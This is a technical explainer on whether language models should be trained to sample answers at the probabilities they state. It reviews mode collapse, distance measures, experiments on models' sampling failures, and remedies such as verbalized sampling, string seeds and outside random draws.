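# Training a language model to sample in line with the probabilities it states

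## The proposal and the probabilities it compares

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece of text is and then picking one. A user can learn about its probabilities by asking it to list the possible answers with a percentage for each, or by asking the plain question many times and counting the replies. The two methods often disagree. Suppose a user wants to visit a Portuguese city for a weekend. When asked for probabilities, the model writes Lisbon 50%, Porto 30%, Faro 20%. When asked for just one city in 100 fresh conversations, it names Lisbon 95 times, Porto four times and Faro once. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found models that described a distribution accurately but gave almost the same answer on every call.

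A possible remedy is to train the model to sample answers at the percentages it writes, so that 100 runs would give about 50 Lisbons, 30 Portos and 20 Faros. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the percentages mean and which of several quantities "the model's probability" refers to.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

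P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering T shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token. Because the draw is random, two runs of the same prompt can differ.

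Raising the temperature would reduce the 95 Lisbons, but no single temperature yields the written 50/30/20. Suppose each city is a single token, with probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 at T = 1. At T = 2 they become 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. Lisbon and Porto reach the written ratio of 5 to 3 at a temperature of about 6.2, while Porto and Faro reach 3 to 2 at about 3.4. (At such temperatures thousands of irrelevant tokens would also become more likely.) *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) makes the general point that a decoding rule can only reshape the probabilities the model already has. If those are wrong, the model itself has to be changed.

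Those probabilities come from training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token across a very large body of text, an objective that rewards matching frequencies. If passages about weekend trips go on to name Porto three times in ten, the best prediction gives Porto a probability of 0.3. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good replies. Preference tuning moves it towards replies that people prefer, or that a reward model built to imitate their judgments scores highly. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Further reinforcement learning may reward answers that pass an automatic check, as in mathematics. None of these later objectives rewards naming Porto in 30 runs out of 100. If raters like Lisbon even slightly better,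 a method that only maximizes ratings ends with Lisbon every time, though developers usually soften this effect by adding a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. Researchers use the term mode collapse when outputs concentrate on one or a few answers although many are valid.

### Five quantities that can pass for the model's probability

| Quantity | How to obtain it | In the city example |
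|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read them from the model's computation at one step | 0.95 for "Lisbon" as the next token |
| Sampling distribution | Run the same prompt many times independently and count the answers | Lisbon 95, Porto 4, Faro 1 |
| Verbalized distribution | Ask the model to write a list of answers with probabilities | Lisbon 50%, Porto 30%, Faro 20% |
| Prompt-given distribution | The user or the task supplies it | "Choose Lisbon half the time, Porto 30%, Faro 20%" |
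| Verbalized confidence | Ask how likely one particular answer is to be correct | "Lisbon hosted the 1998 World Exposition: 90% sure" |

Token probabilities and the sampling distribution nearly coincide when the reply is a single word and the temperature is 1. They come apart once replies get longer. "Lisbon", "I'd suggest Lisbon" and "Try the capital, Lisbon" are three strings with one answer, so someone has to decide which strings count as the same. Arabi and colleagues write this down with a parser φ, a rule that extracts the answer from a response. The probability of answer x is then the sum over all responses that contain it:

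π(x) = Σ P(y), over every response y with φ(y) = x

Each P(y) is the product of the probabilities of every token in the response. The gap between token probabilities and P(y) is wider for models that write out reasoning before they answer. The reasoning may lead to Lisbon in one run and Porto in another, and either way the next-token probability may be 0.99 when the model names the city. Any single run then looks certain even though the sampling distribution is spread out. Getting the right probability requires repeated runs or a sum over all possible reasoning.

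A model can give a verbalized distribution in a single run. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark of behavioural-science tasks, the model gets one question about a population and writes the whole distribution as text. But that text is also sampled, so a second request might produce different probabilities, such as 45/35/20. Anyone who uses the stated distribution as a target has to choose between taking one answer and averaging several.

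The most important distinction for the proposal is between a verbalized distribution, which the model states itself, and one given in the prompt. *Sample What You Say* trains models to match prompt-given distributions, although its subtitle, "Aligning Language Models to Sample the Distributions They State", could suggest that the targets are the model's own estimates. The prompt names the type of distribution and its parameters, and usually includes the full table of probabilities. An instruction to choose Lisbon half the time has a right answer, and a model that follows it shows that it can randomize on request. Probabilities that the model lists itself, such as 50/30/20, are estimates, and they can be poor however closely its samples follow them.

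Verbalized confidence is the stated probability that a single answer is true. "Lisbon 50%" in a list of weekend trips is a different kind of probability, since no city there is correct. The two kinds differ even on a factual question. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, the probability that one specific answer is right, from uncertainty, which is how widely the model's belief is spread over all possible answers.

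### Measuring the disagreement

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions p and q:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For the cities,

TV = ½ (|0.95 − 0.50| + |0.04 − 0.30| + |0.01 − 0.20|) = ½ (0.45 + 0.26 + 0.19) = 0.45

For the samples to match the list, 45 of every 100 replies would have to name a different city. The distance also counts answers outside the list. If three of the four Porto replies had been Sintra, which has no probability in the list, the distance would be 0.48.

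Even a perfect sampler rarely gets a TV of zero, for the same reason that 100 fair coin flips rarely give exactly 50 heads. Sampling from a true 50/30/20 distribution gives an expected TV of about 0.05 with 100 draws and about 0.17 with ten. Arabi and colleagues therefore report excess TV, which is the measured TV minus a perfect sampler's average TV with the same number of draws. They estimate that average by simulation. In the city example, excess TV is about 0.40, so chance explains little of the gap. The correction matters more with few draws or many possible answers, where raw TV can make a good sampler look bad.

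Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also measures how far one distribution is from another, but the order of comparison changes the result:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln (p(x) / q(x))

For the cities, the KL divergence is 0.88 with the written list as p and the samples as q, and 0.50 with the two swapped. If Faro had never come up and Porto had taken its one run, the first figure would be infinite, because the list gives Faro some probability and the samples give it none, while the second would rise only to 0.52. The designer of a training objective based on KL divergence therefore has to choose between putting the list first, which penalizes the model heavily for leaving out answers, and putting the samples first, which penalizes it for producing answers that the list makes rare.

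Calibration is agreement between stated or computed probabilities and observed frequencies. The term is ambiguous unless one specifies which frequencies, but it usually refers to the frequencies of correct answers. Hu and colleagues state this condition formally as Pr(C = 1 | S = t) = t for every t, where S is the confidence score and C equals 1 when the answer is correct. For example, nine in ten of the answers to which the model assigns 90% confidence should be correct. One could also compare the probabilities in the city list with how often the model itself names each city, or with how often travellers go there. A list may match one of these frequencies well and the other badly, and the training proposal acts only on the model's own choices.

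### The procedure

Spelled out, the proposal has five steps.

1. Ask the model, in a separate call, for the possible answers to a prompt and a probability for each.
2. Parse the text into a distribution. Merge duplicates such as "Porto" and "Oporto", rescale the numbers if they add up to 97 or 104, and discard lists that a program cannot read.
3. Hold that distribution fixed as the target.
4. Sample plain answers to the original prompt, with the list out of view, and adjust the model so that answers it gives too rarely become likelier and answers it gives too often become less likely.
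5. On prompts absent from the training, elicit new lists, draw new samples and measure the distance again.

Step 3 freezes the list because the model could otherwise close the gap by changing its stated probabilities instead of its answers. It could write Lisbon 95%, Porto 4%, Faro 1%, which would be consistent with its answers but restore no variety. Even with the list frozen during training, the model might not still write 50/30/20 afterwards, since the same weights produce the list and the answers, and changing them for one may disturb the other. Step 5 therefore elicits new lists instead of only comparing new samples with the old numbers. New prompts also guard against memorization, since a model could learn the right mix of Portuguese cities and still name one Spanish city in 95 runs out of 100.

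The parser needs strict rules for awkward cases, because training can exploit loose ones. During training, Arabi and colleagues put every unreadable or invalid reply into an extra category with a target probability of zero, so that the model gains nothing by rambling. In evaluation, they leave such replies out of the distance calculation and report their rate separately. If the model writes its own list of answers, the rules must also cover sampled answers that aren't on it. "Sintra", for example, may be a mistake or a good answer that the model forgot to list.

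### Reasons to want the match

The most developed motive for the proposal is simulated surveys. Some social scientists use a model in place of human respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. They describe a persona in the prompt, treat each call as one draw from that persona's possible responses, and add up the results. The totals are meaningful only if the calls really are draws. If the model estimates that 500 of 1,000 travellers would choose Lisbon, but 950 of the 1,000 it simulates do, the survey is a poor one. A researcher who needs only the totals can take them from the model's written list of probabilities, without any training. The case for training rests on uses that, as Jang and colleagues point out, need a separate output for each simulated person.

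A second use is randomized choice. A software agent that audits one file in five should be unpredictable, as should a player in a game where a fixed move loses. Hu and colleagues add two techniques that depend on faithful sampling: best-of-N generation, in which a system produces several candidates and keeps the best, and estimates of uncertainty from repeated runs. For a single choice among three cities, a few lines of code can read the model's list, draw a random number and return a city such as "Porto", which will match the list better than any training. Such code is less useful when the choice sits in the middle of a longer text or when there are too many possible answers to list.

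Varied writing is the obvious example of both difficulties, and it matters for synthetic data as well as for fiction. Hu and colleagues warn that narrow outputs can enter the next generation's training data and make those models narrower too. But the procedure is weakest here because it requires a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and nobody can list all the acceptable short stories. Arabi and colleagues confine their own method to finite sets of outcomes and leave free-form text as a next step.

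The last motive is that the spread of a model's answers could show the user how unsure the model is. Suppose the question is factual, and the model's beliefs in three candidate answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all well calibrated. If its samples follow those beliefs, ten runs will show uncertainty that a single confident reply would not. But sampling in proportion to belief makes the model right only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time, compared with 50% if it always gave its best guess. A user who asks only once is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer, and never sees the spread. So the proposal suits questions with many acceptable answers better than questions with one, unless somebody will run the question repeatedly and compare the answers.

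### Demski's essay and the wider idea

One statement of the broader ambition is *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, an essay dated 9 January 2026 by Abram Demski, who works mainly on agent foundations (the theory of idealized reasoning agents). Demski regards base models as very good statistical models and thinks that adding chat training weakens their integrity. Demski would rather train models to satisfy the consistency rules of probability, and connects this with a kind of honesty, in the sense that users know what they are getting when they ask for something, not that the model tells the truth.

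In one of Demski's examples, a relative gave an assistant samples of his emails so that it could learn his style. The assistant summarized the style in stock phrases, and the emails it wrote from the summary sounded nothing like him. A good summary would make the model more likely to produce the original emails when writing from it. Demski proposes training models so that an operation and its inverse agree in this way, for instance by penalizing the KL divergence between a direct inference and the same inference worked out backwards through Bayes' theorem.

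Demski makes two other suggestions about sampling. The first is to counter the loss of variety by adding many training tasks in which the model draws from a distribution, such as random numbers, baby names at their frequencies in a given year, or the outputs of a program that involves chance. Demski hopes that skill at sampling would carry over to other requests. The second is to train models to report probabilities and correlations when asked, which could make them useful for examining their own behaviour. Demski concedes that this carries a danger, because a model that knows more about itself has more situational awareness.

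Demski's essay reports no experiments and does not describe eliciting a list of probabilities, freezing it and training the model's samples to match it. The essay's sampling tasks take their frequencies from data or from the task itself, and its suggestion about reported probabilities is separate from those tasks. Training on known distributions was not new in January 2026, since Arabi and colleagues trace supervised training on a stated distribution to 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues. Demski adds a reason to care whether different outputs of one model agree, even when no outside answer is available.

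### Agreement and truth

Hu and colleagues' classification of language model failures helps to place the proposal. It distinguishes four types of miscalibration by the signal examined and what that signal should track. Probabilistic miscalibration is a failure to sample from a distribution specified in the prompt, such as producing 95 Lisbons after an instruction to choose Lisbon half the time. Semantic miscalibration is confidence that does not track correctness. Distributional miscalibration is output that covers too little of the range of valid answers, judged against a reference such as what travellers actually choose. Metacognitive miscalibration is a model's misjudgment of its own competence, as when it quotes a train time from memory although it could have looked up the timetable. The types overlap, and a fabricated legal citation can be both semantic and metacognitive miscalibration.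 Hu and colleagues offer the scheme as a diagnostic aid and do not claim that miscalibration is the sole cause of the failures.

Training a model on a list it wrote itself doesn't fit any of the four types exactly. It resembles the probabilistic type, but the target comes from the model instead of the prompt, so nobody has checked it. Hu and colleagues argue that all four types share an inability to represent uncertainty accurately, so fixing one might help with the others. They also present the opposing view, that the four have separate causes and need separate remedies. They reply that old failures return in new forms, but this doesn't establish whether better sampling would improve factual confidence, for example.

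Training a model to sample in line with its stated probabilities does not make those probabilities or its answers accurate. Suppose real travellers choose Lisbon, Porto and Faro in the proportions 20/50/30. The model's answers are at a TV of 0.75 from the travellers' choices before training, and 0.30 once they follow the stated list of 50/30/20. If the travellers instead split 90/6/4, training increases the distance from 0.05 to 0.40. The trained answers match the list equally well in both cases, but whether training brings them closer to the travellers' choices depends on how accurate the list is.

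The probabilities a model lists can be inaccurate even when it seems to understand the question. Arabi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on standard distributions. For five families, it correctly named the type and parameters for at least 90% of the targets. But when it listed probabilities for targets from another set of families, the lists had a median TV of 0.71 from the correct distribution, as far off as the model's own draws. If those lists had been the training target, matching them perfectly would have left the model about as far from the correct distribution as it began.

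## Tests that ask a model to describe a distribution and then sample from it

A model can miss a target distribution because it misunderstands the target, or because it understands the target but cannot vary its answers to match. The small Qwen model got both its lists and its draws wrong, but larger models can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. Jang and colleagues showed this by stating a distribution in the prompt and asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either to describe it or to sample from it. They made 200 calls per sampling condition at a temperature of 1.

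### One answer where the prompt asks for a mixture

When the prompt called for A with probability 70% and B with 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, it answered B in all 200. The instruction evidently affected the model's answers, but the model responded as if only one answer were correct. With a 50/30/20 target, the same shape as the written list of Portuguese cities, its answers split roughly 98/2/1. When another target put half the probability on 1 and half on 5, GPT-4o correctly avoided 2, 3 and 4 but also never answered 5.

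The model did no better when the prompt gave no table of probabilities. Asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. Between 1 and 10 it chose 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. With 42 forbidden, it favored 37 instead, returning it in 52% of calls.

Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on five targets: a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 split and two uneven distributions over five options. They used eight of the prompts to request one answer per call and the other two to request a description of the whole distribution.

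| What the prompt adds or requests | Mean TV over five targets |
|---|---|
| One answer, with no further help | 0.52 |
| A report of the model's past frequencies and a request to correct them | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear earlier instructions | 0.48 |
| The same report, phrased as being about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| A warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
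| Four reasoning steps to carry out silently | 0.43 |
| Instructions to draw a number between 0 and 1 and look up the answer | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers in one call | 0.03 |
| Probabilities in one call, from which ordinary code draws the answers | 0.03 |

A model that always gave each target's most likely answer would have an average distance of 0.54, so the plain request, at 0.52, was barely better than no randomness. Some prompts helped on some targets and hurt on others. For instance, the warning about mode collapse cut the distance from 0.30 to 0.125 on the 70/30 target but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on one of the five-way targets.

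Drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and looking up the corresponding answer is a correct way to sample. For the 70/30 target, the model should make up a number u and answer A if u is below 0.7. GPT-4o's numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the rule gave A every time. Step-by-step reasoning can't make the answers random if the number the model makes up isn't random. On one of the five-way targets, only 20% of the model's answers matched the u it had just written.

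The list of 20 answers succeeded because GPT-4o gave each outcome its expected share of the answers rather than sampling at random. Across ten calls, it wrote its lists in almost the same order each time, and for the fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. On the uniform target, its 200 listed numbers had a TV of exactly zero, whereas 200 random draws would have a TV of about 0.06 on average. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to one item, the distances returned to between 0.30 and 0.60.

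### Copying and knowing

The two describing prompts may have required only copying. If the prompt says that A has probability 70% and B has 30%, a model can score perfectly by repeating those numbers. Jang and colleagues accept that describing is easier than sampling, but reply that this asymmetry is their point, since applications such as simulated surveys depend on sampling. Their reply is fair about sampling, because the results rule out the possibility that GPT-4o misread the target. But it does not show that a model's own estimates are accurate, and the training proposal would use those estimates as its target.

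Better evidence comes from tests in which copying is not enough. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 11 sets of 100 coin flips generated by ordinary code. For each set, they asked the model whether the flips came from a coin with a particular bias, and repeated the question for 11 biases. The model reliably rejected the wrong biases but also rejected a few correct ones, where chance had pushed the counts slightly off. When the researchers asked the same questions about flips the model had produced itself, its accuracy dropped sharply, largely because those flips contained too many ones. Llama could therefore recognize a distribution from data without being able to reproduce that distribution in its own samples.

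In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) left the distribution out of the prompt. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2024 training work.) In one example, a model asked directly to name a US state answered California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities and averaged ten such lists, the result closely matched how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). The model could not have produced this match by copying from the prompt, because the prompt contained no distribution.

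The example also shows that such lists may estimate how often text mentions each state rather than how many people live there. New York appears most often in RedPajama and Washington third most often, presumably because both are also the names of cities, so a list that matched those counts would be a poor guide to where Americans live. Jang and colleagues also found that written distributions were more accurate than sampled answers on opinion surveys whose results were not in the prompt. This is a stricter test because the distributions are compared with people's answers.

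### Newer models and an exploitable patrol

Models later than GPT-4o fail less consistently. Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five other model families and counted a plain request as failing when its TV exceeded 0.20. It failed in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target, while the list of 20 answers succeeded in all 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 varied its answers much more. It gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of the calls and covered 59 of the 100 numbers, where a uniform sampler would cover about 87. Its mean TV on the five targets was 0.29, clearly better than GPT-4o's 0.52, but its TV on one five-way target was still 0.50.

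Most of these models answer without reasoning first. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) concentrated on models that reason at length before answering, from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. They collected 1,024 independent answers for each distribution and ran goodness-of-fit tests, which give the probability that a true sampler would stray at least as far from the target as the model did. Every model they tabulated failed on uniform digits, uniform decimals and the bell curve. The best result, Gemini 3.0 Pro's on the bell curve, had a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴². This probability depends partly on the number of draws, because a large sample exposes even modest errors, so it is a poor measure of how much the errors matter.

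The reasoning was often sound until the model had to choose. For example, one summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a correct description of a uniform choice among ten digits and a claim to have run an internal random number generator that produced a 3, but the model then answered 8.

Some of the bias came from the order of the options. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from left, right, up, down and fire, the answers favoured "up". After they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the answers favoured "left" and "right" instead. In both versions, the third word in the list was among those favoured. Similarly, when Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions, they tended to put the correct answer at C.

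To measure the practical consequences, Gu and colleagues set up a security game. A model guards four servers and inspects one per request, and an attacker who has studied its past choices attacks the server it inspects least. The attack succeeds if the model inspects a different server, so the model's best policy is to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. The prompt told the models to use equal probabilities, so they did not have to work out the strategy. Over 1,024 calls, an attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which each inspected one server only about once in a thousand requests.

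Later models may not all fail this way. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest models in the two sets of tests, are no longer their makers' latest, and GPT-5.4's results show that collapse can differ greatly between models.

### Why a higher temperature does not repair the error

The obvious fix is to raise the temperature, but the required setting is far outside the usable range. Under the formula for token probabilities, the odds between answers A and B depend only on the difference between their scores and on the temperature:

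P(A) / P(B) = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

Setting the left side to the desired odds and solving for T gives

T = (z_A − z_B) / ln(P(A) / P(B))

A 70/30 split means odds of 7 to 3, and ln(7/3) is 0.847, so a score gap of 14 nats needs a temperature of 14 / 0.847, or about 16.5. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 on GPT-4o, which needs a temperature of about 17.4. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At that setting B would appear about once in 1,600 calls, and at a temperature of 1 about once in 2.5 million.

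Without the instruction to sample, the gap between the two answers was 6.5 nats, equivalent to one B in about 670 calls. Adding a request for 30% B more than doubled the gap, making B even rarer.

Even if the interface set no limit on temperature, raising it would not help much, because each prompt needs its own temperature. On the 50/30/20 target, the gap between the top two answers was 3.75 nats, which requires a temperature of about 7.3. On an uneven five-way target, the gap exceeded 16 nats, which requires a temperature above 55. Calculating the right temperature requires knowing the target distribution, and anyone who knows it could sample from it directly. When Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as far as 10, the answers still failed the goodness-of-fit tests, and a growing share of them were unreadable.

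### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Models describe a distribution better than they sample from it, so a user can ask for a description and choose from that. Zhang and colleagues call this verbalized sampling. They prompt the model for five possible responses to a query, each with a numerical probability. The user or a program then picks one at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities, and calls the model again if more responses are needed. A variant limits the responses to those with a probability below 0.10, which pushes the model towards less common ideas.

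They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that reply is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a varied list. The model can therefore produce variety while remaining as predictable as before.

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state. They collected 100 answers per question and averaged the results over several models. Direct questions produced 10% of the possible correct answers, while verbalized sampling produced 67%. The KL divergence from the answer frequencies in the RedPajama text fell from 14.43 to 3.50 with verbalized sampling, and the share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%.

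Most of that gain came from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. A prompt that requested 20 answers without probabilities covered 64% of the possibilities and had a KL divergence of 4.27. These scores count the answers in the lists and ignore the probabilities attached to them, so they measure the range of a model's lists more than the accuracy of its stated probabilities. In creative writing, the results were mixed. Human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, the plain list made almost no difference (2.74 against 2.76), but adding probabilities raised the score to 3.06.

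When a model lists many samples in one reply, code should choose which one to use. Gu and colleagues asked models for 1,024 random values in one reply and compared the opening values of different replies. The first and second values did not follow the target distribution, even where the batch as a whole came close to it, so a user who always takes the first value still gets biased samples.

### Making randomness from a string

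In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt a model to write a complicated random string and then use the whole string to choose its answer. The model gives one answer per call, and the answers are well distributed across calls without any outside help. The models used their own methods to turn the string into a choice, most often adding up the character codes (the standard numbers that computers assign to characters) and taking the remainder after division.

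For the 50/30/20 list of cities, a model could write a string, add up its character codes, and take the remainder after dividing by 10, with 0–4 assigned to Lisbon, 5–7 to Porto and 8–9 to Faro. Suppose it writes the string x4Tq9. The character codes are 120, 52, 84, 113 and 57, which add up to 426. The remainder is 6, so the answer is Porto.

The method works because small amounts of randomness accumulate. Consider a choice between two options that depends on whether the sum is odd or even, and suppose each character is a poor coin, with an odd code 70% of the time. If the characters are independent, the sum's distance from an even split after n characters is

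½ × (2 × 0.2)ⁿ

where 0.2 is each character's own distance from 50/50. One character leaves an error of 0.2, five leave 0.005, and ten leave about 0.00005. Real strings aren't made of independent characters. Misaki and Akiba therefore also prove a bound for correlated ones, which assumes that no character is ever close to certain and that the model applies a randomly chosen hash function (a rule that scrambles the string into a number).

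In their tests, each with 100 calls repeated ten times, GPT-4o's total variation distance (TV) on a 30/70 choice fell from 0.30 to 0.108. A perfect sampler would score about 0.04, so most of the excess disappeared. With nine options, the distance fell from 0.63 to 0.22, which is a large improvement but still poor sampling. Two models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, performed almost as well as a standard random number generator. DeepSeek-R1 also played 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns. It roughly broke even on average with the string method, but lost more than it won with an ordinary instruction to randomize.

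Gu and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. They gave models the code of a random number generator to execute by hand. The models did this well when the prompt supplied a starting number, or seed, but when they had to invent the seed, they kept choosing the same few. The two findings are compatible if the difference comes from the length of the string. A short seed carries little randomness when a model repeatedly picks the same ones, but a long string can carry enough even if every character is biased, provided the model uses all of it. Misaki and Akiba saw the method fail when a model used only the first character of a string that tended to start the same way. They also warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often cannot do the arithmetic.

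### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, a classical technique that turns draws from an easy distribution into draws from a harder one. Suppose the target is to answer 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3.

1. Ordinary code flips a fair coin and puts the result, 1 or 0, in the prompt as a proposed answer, along with descriptions of the target and the fair coin.
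2. The model decides whether to accept the proposal. The correct probability of accepting answer x is P(x) / (M × Q(x)), where P is the target, Q is the fair coin, and M is the largest value of P(x) / Q(x). Here M is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. The model should always accept a 1 and should accept a 0 with probability 0.3 / (1.4 × 0.5), or about 0.43.
3. If the model rejects the proposal, the code flips again.

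Out of 100 flips, about 50 are ones, which are all accepted, and about 21 of the 50 zeros are accepted. The accepted ones and zeros are in the ratio 70 to 30. Each accepted answer takes 1.4 calls on average, and this average never exceeds two when the source is a fair coin.

Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on 101 coins with biases from 0 to 1. The average total variation distance per coin fell from 0.20 with direct requests to 0.06, while a perfect sampler would average about 0.03 with 100 draws. The three other models they tested also improved. The benefit shrinks as the number of possible outcomes grows. With six outcomes, Llama's average distance fell only from 0.37 to 0.25.

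A model that cannot flip a biased coin can still get close to the target by randomly accepting or rejecting proposals, partly because a fair coin supplies some of the randomness. In the example, the model should accept every 1, so it only has to decide about the zeros. If it accepts 53% of them instead of 43%, the final frequencies are off by only about five percentage points. But the model does not carry out the algorithm correctly. In one recorded reply, it calculated an acceptance probability of 0.33, noted that it had no random numbers, and rejected the proposal because 0.33 is less than one half. If it always reasoned this way, a 75/25 target would come out as 100/0. Explicit instructions to calculate M correctly raised the average distance from 0.06 to 0.07. The method depends on leftover variation in the model's decisions, which a more careful model might not have.

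### Drawing the answer outside the model

The simplest remedy is to let code draw from the model's written list, so the model makes no random decision. This was the last of the ten prompts that Jang and colleagues tried, and its mean TV of 0.03 is no larger than chance alone would produce with 200 draws. It also needs only one call to the model for any number of answers, while every other method needs new calls.

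An agent that can run code might use it to draw the samples. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models wrote sensible Python code for random choices, but each run started in a fresh environment that apparently used the same seed, so the answers kept repeating. Telling the model to seed the generator with the current time fixed this when the model complied, which Gemini 3.0 Pro did consistently and Gemini 2.5 models did not. Runs that started at nearly the same moment could still produce related answers. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls.

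Another option is to put a fresh random number in the prompt and let the model convert it into a sample. In one example, the prompt supplied 0.639 and asked for a uniform choice among seven colours. Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by seven, rounded the result down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose purple. With supplied numbers, Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the goodness-of-fit test for uniform digits, and those with 8 billion or more also passed for the bell curve. The same models had failed without a supplied number, so their difficulty was in producing randomness rather than applying it.

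### When these remedies make training unnecessary

An outside draw is enough for any single choice among a few known options, such as the server patrol. Code can also handle a series of such choices by drawing at each step, however many combinations there are.

Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for improving the model's own sampling anyway. Some systems give the model no tools, or restrict them for security. And users who see a model reason correctly about probabilities may trust it to sample, without knowing to check. Training could help these users because it changes how the model answers an ordinary question. The string method can provide some of the same benefit, since an operator can put its instructions in the system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation). But it requires extra text on each call and a capable model.

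Open-ended requests have no complete list of replies for a program to sample from. The five jokes in Zhang and colleagues' illustration have stated probabilities of 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to 0.47, which leaves more than half of the probability for jokes the model didn't list. A program can still choose among the listed replies, and Zhang and colleagues did this at every turn of simulated conversations about donating to charity. The simulated donations were closer to those of real participants than with direct prompting. But this method samples only from the short list that the model happened to write on that occasion.

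Other methods add variety without any list. Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 open-ended requests and collected eight replies to each. On average, 4.7 of the eight were distinct with an ordinary request for variety, 5.6 at a higher temperature and 6.2 with the string method. For creative requests, the model often built a template and used different parts of the string to fill in each element, which a single outside draw could not do. Jang and colleagues increased variety by rewording the question from call to call. When they asked Qwen3-8B for a survey respondent's city of residence, the spread of answers grew from the equivalent of about 1.5 equally likely cities to about 11. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The open-ended requests had no target frequencies, so none of these results shows that the answers appeared at the right frequencies.

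The proposed training also needs a complete list of answers to set its target. It can therefore help with open-ended tasks only if learning to sample faithfully from short lists also makes the model's answers more varied, and in the right proportions, when a question has no list.

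## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Sampling usually gets worse during supervised instruction tuning, and worse again during preference tuning. This only partly supports the idea that preference tuning causes the mismatch between the distributions models describe and the ones they sample from. If it did, base models should sample well, supervised instruction tuning should do little harm, and the problem should begin with RLHF or DPO. Researchers can check this without training anything, because some developers publish the base model alongside the finished assistant, and a few publish every stage in between.

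### Base models and the assistants built from them

Jang and colleagues tested three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions on the five targets from the GPT-4o prompt tests. They sampled 200 answers per target from each model.

| Model | Post-training | Mean TV, base | Mean TV, tuned | Targets missed by more than 0.20, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLHF-based | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 and 4 |
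| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Supervised only | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 and 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Several stages, including DPO | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 and 5 |

The tuned model did worse on average than the base model in every family, and a repeat with a different random seed gave the same order. Tuned Qwen had collapsed completely, with a distance on each target exactly equal to that of a model that always gives the same answer. Mistral's result is hard to attribute to preference tuning, because public descriptions of its post-training mention no RLHF, yet the gap between its base and tuned models is larger than Llama's.

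The base models did not sample well either. All three failed both of the uneven five-way targets, with distances between 0.30 and 0.37, so post-training worsened an existing weakness.

Tuned Llama did better than base Llama on one target, a 70/30 split. It came within 0.02, about the error expected from chance alone with 200 draws, while the base model was off by 0.15. But the same tuned model was off by 0.41 when asked for a fair coin, giving one side about 91% of the time. A model that could adjust its odds on request would be unlikely to manage 70/30 but fail at 50/50, so the good score was probably luck.

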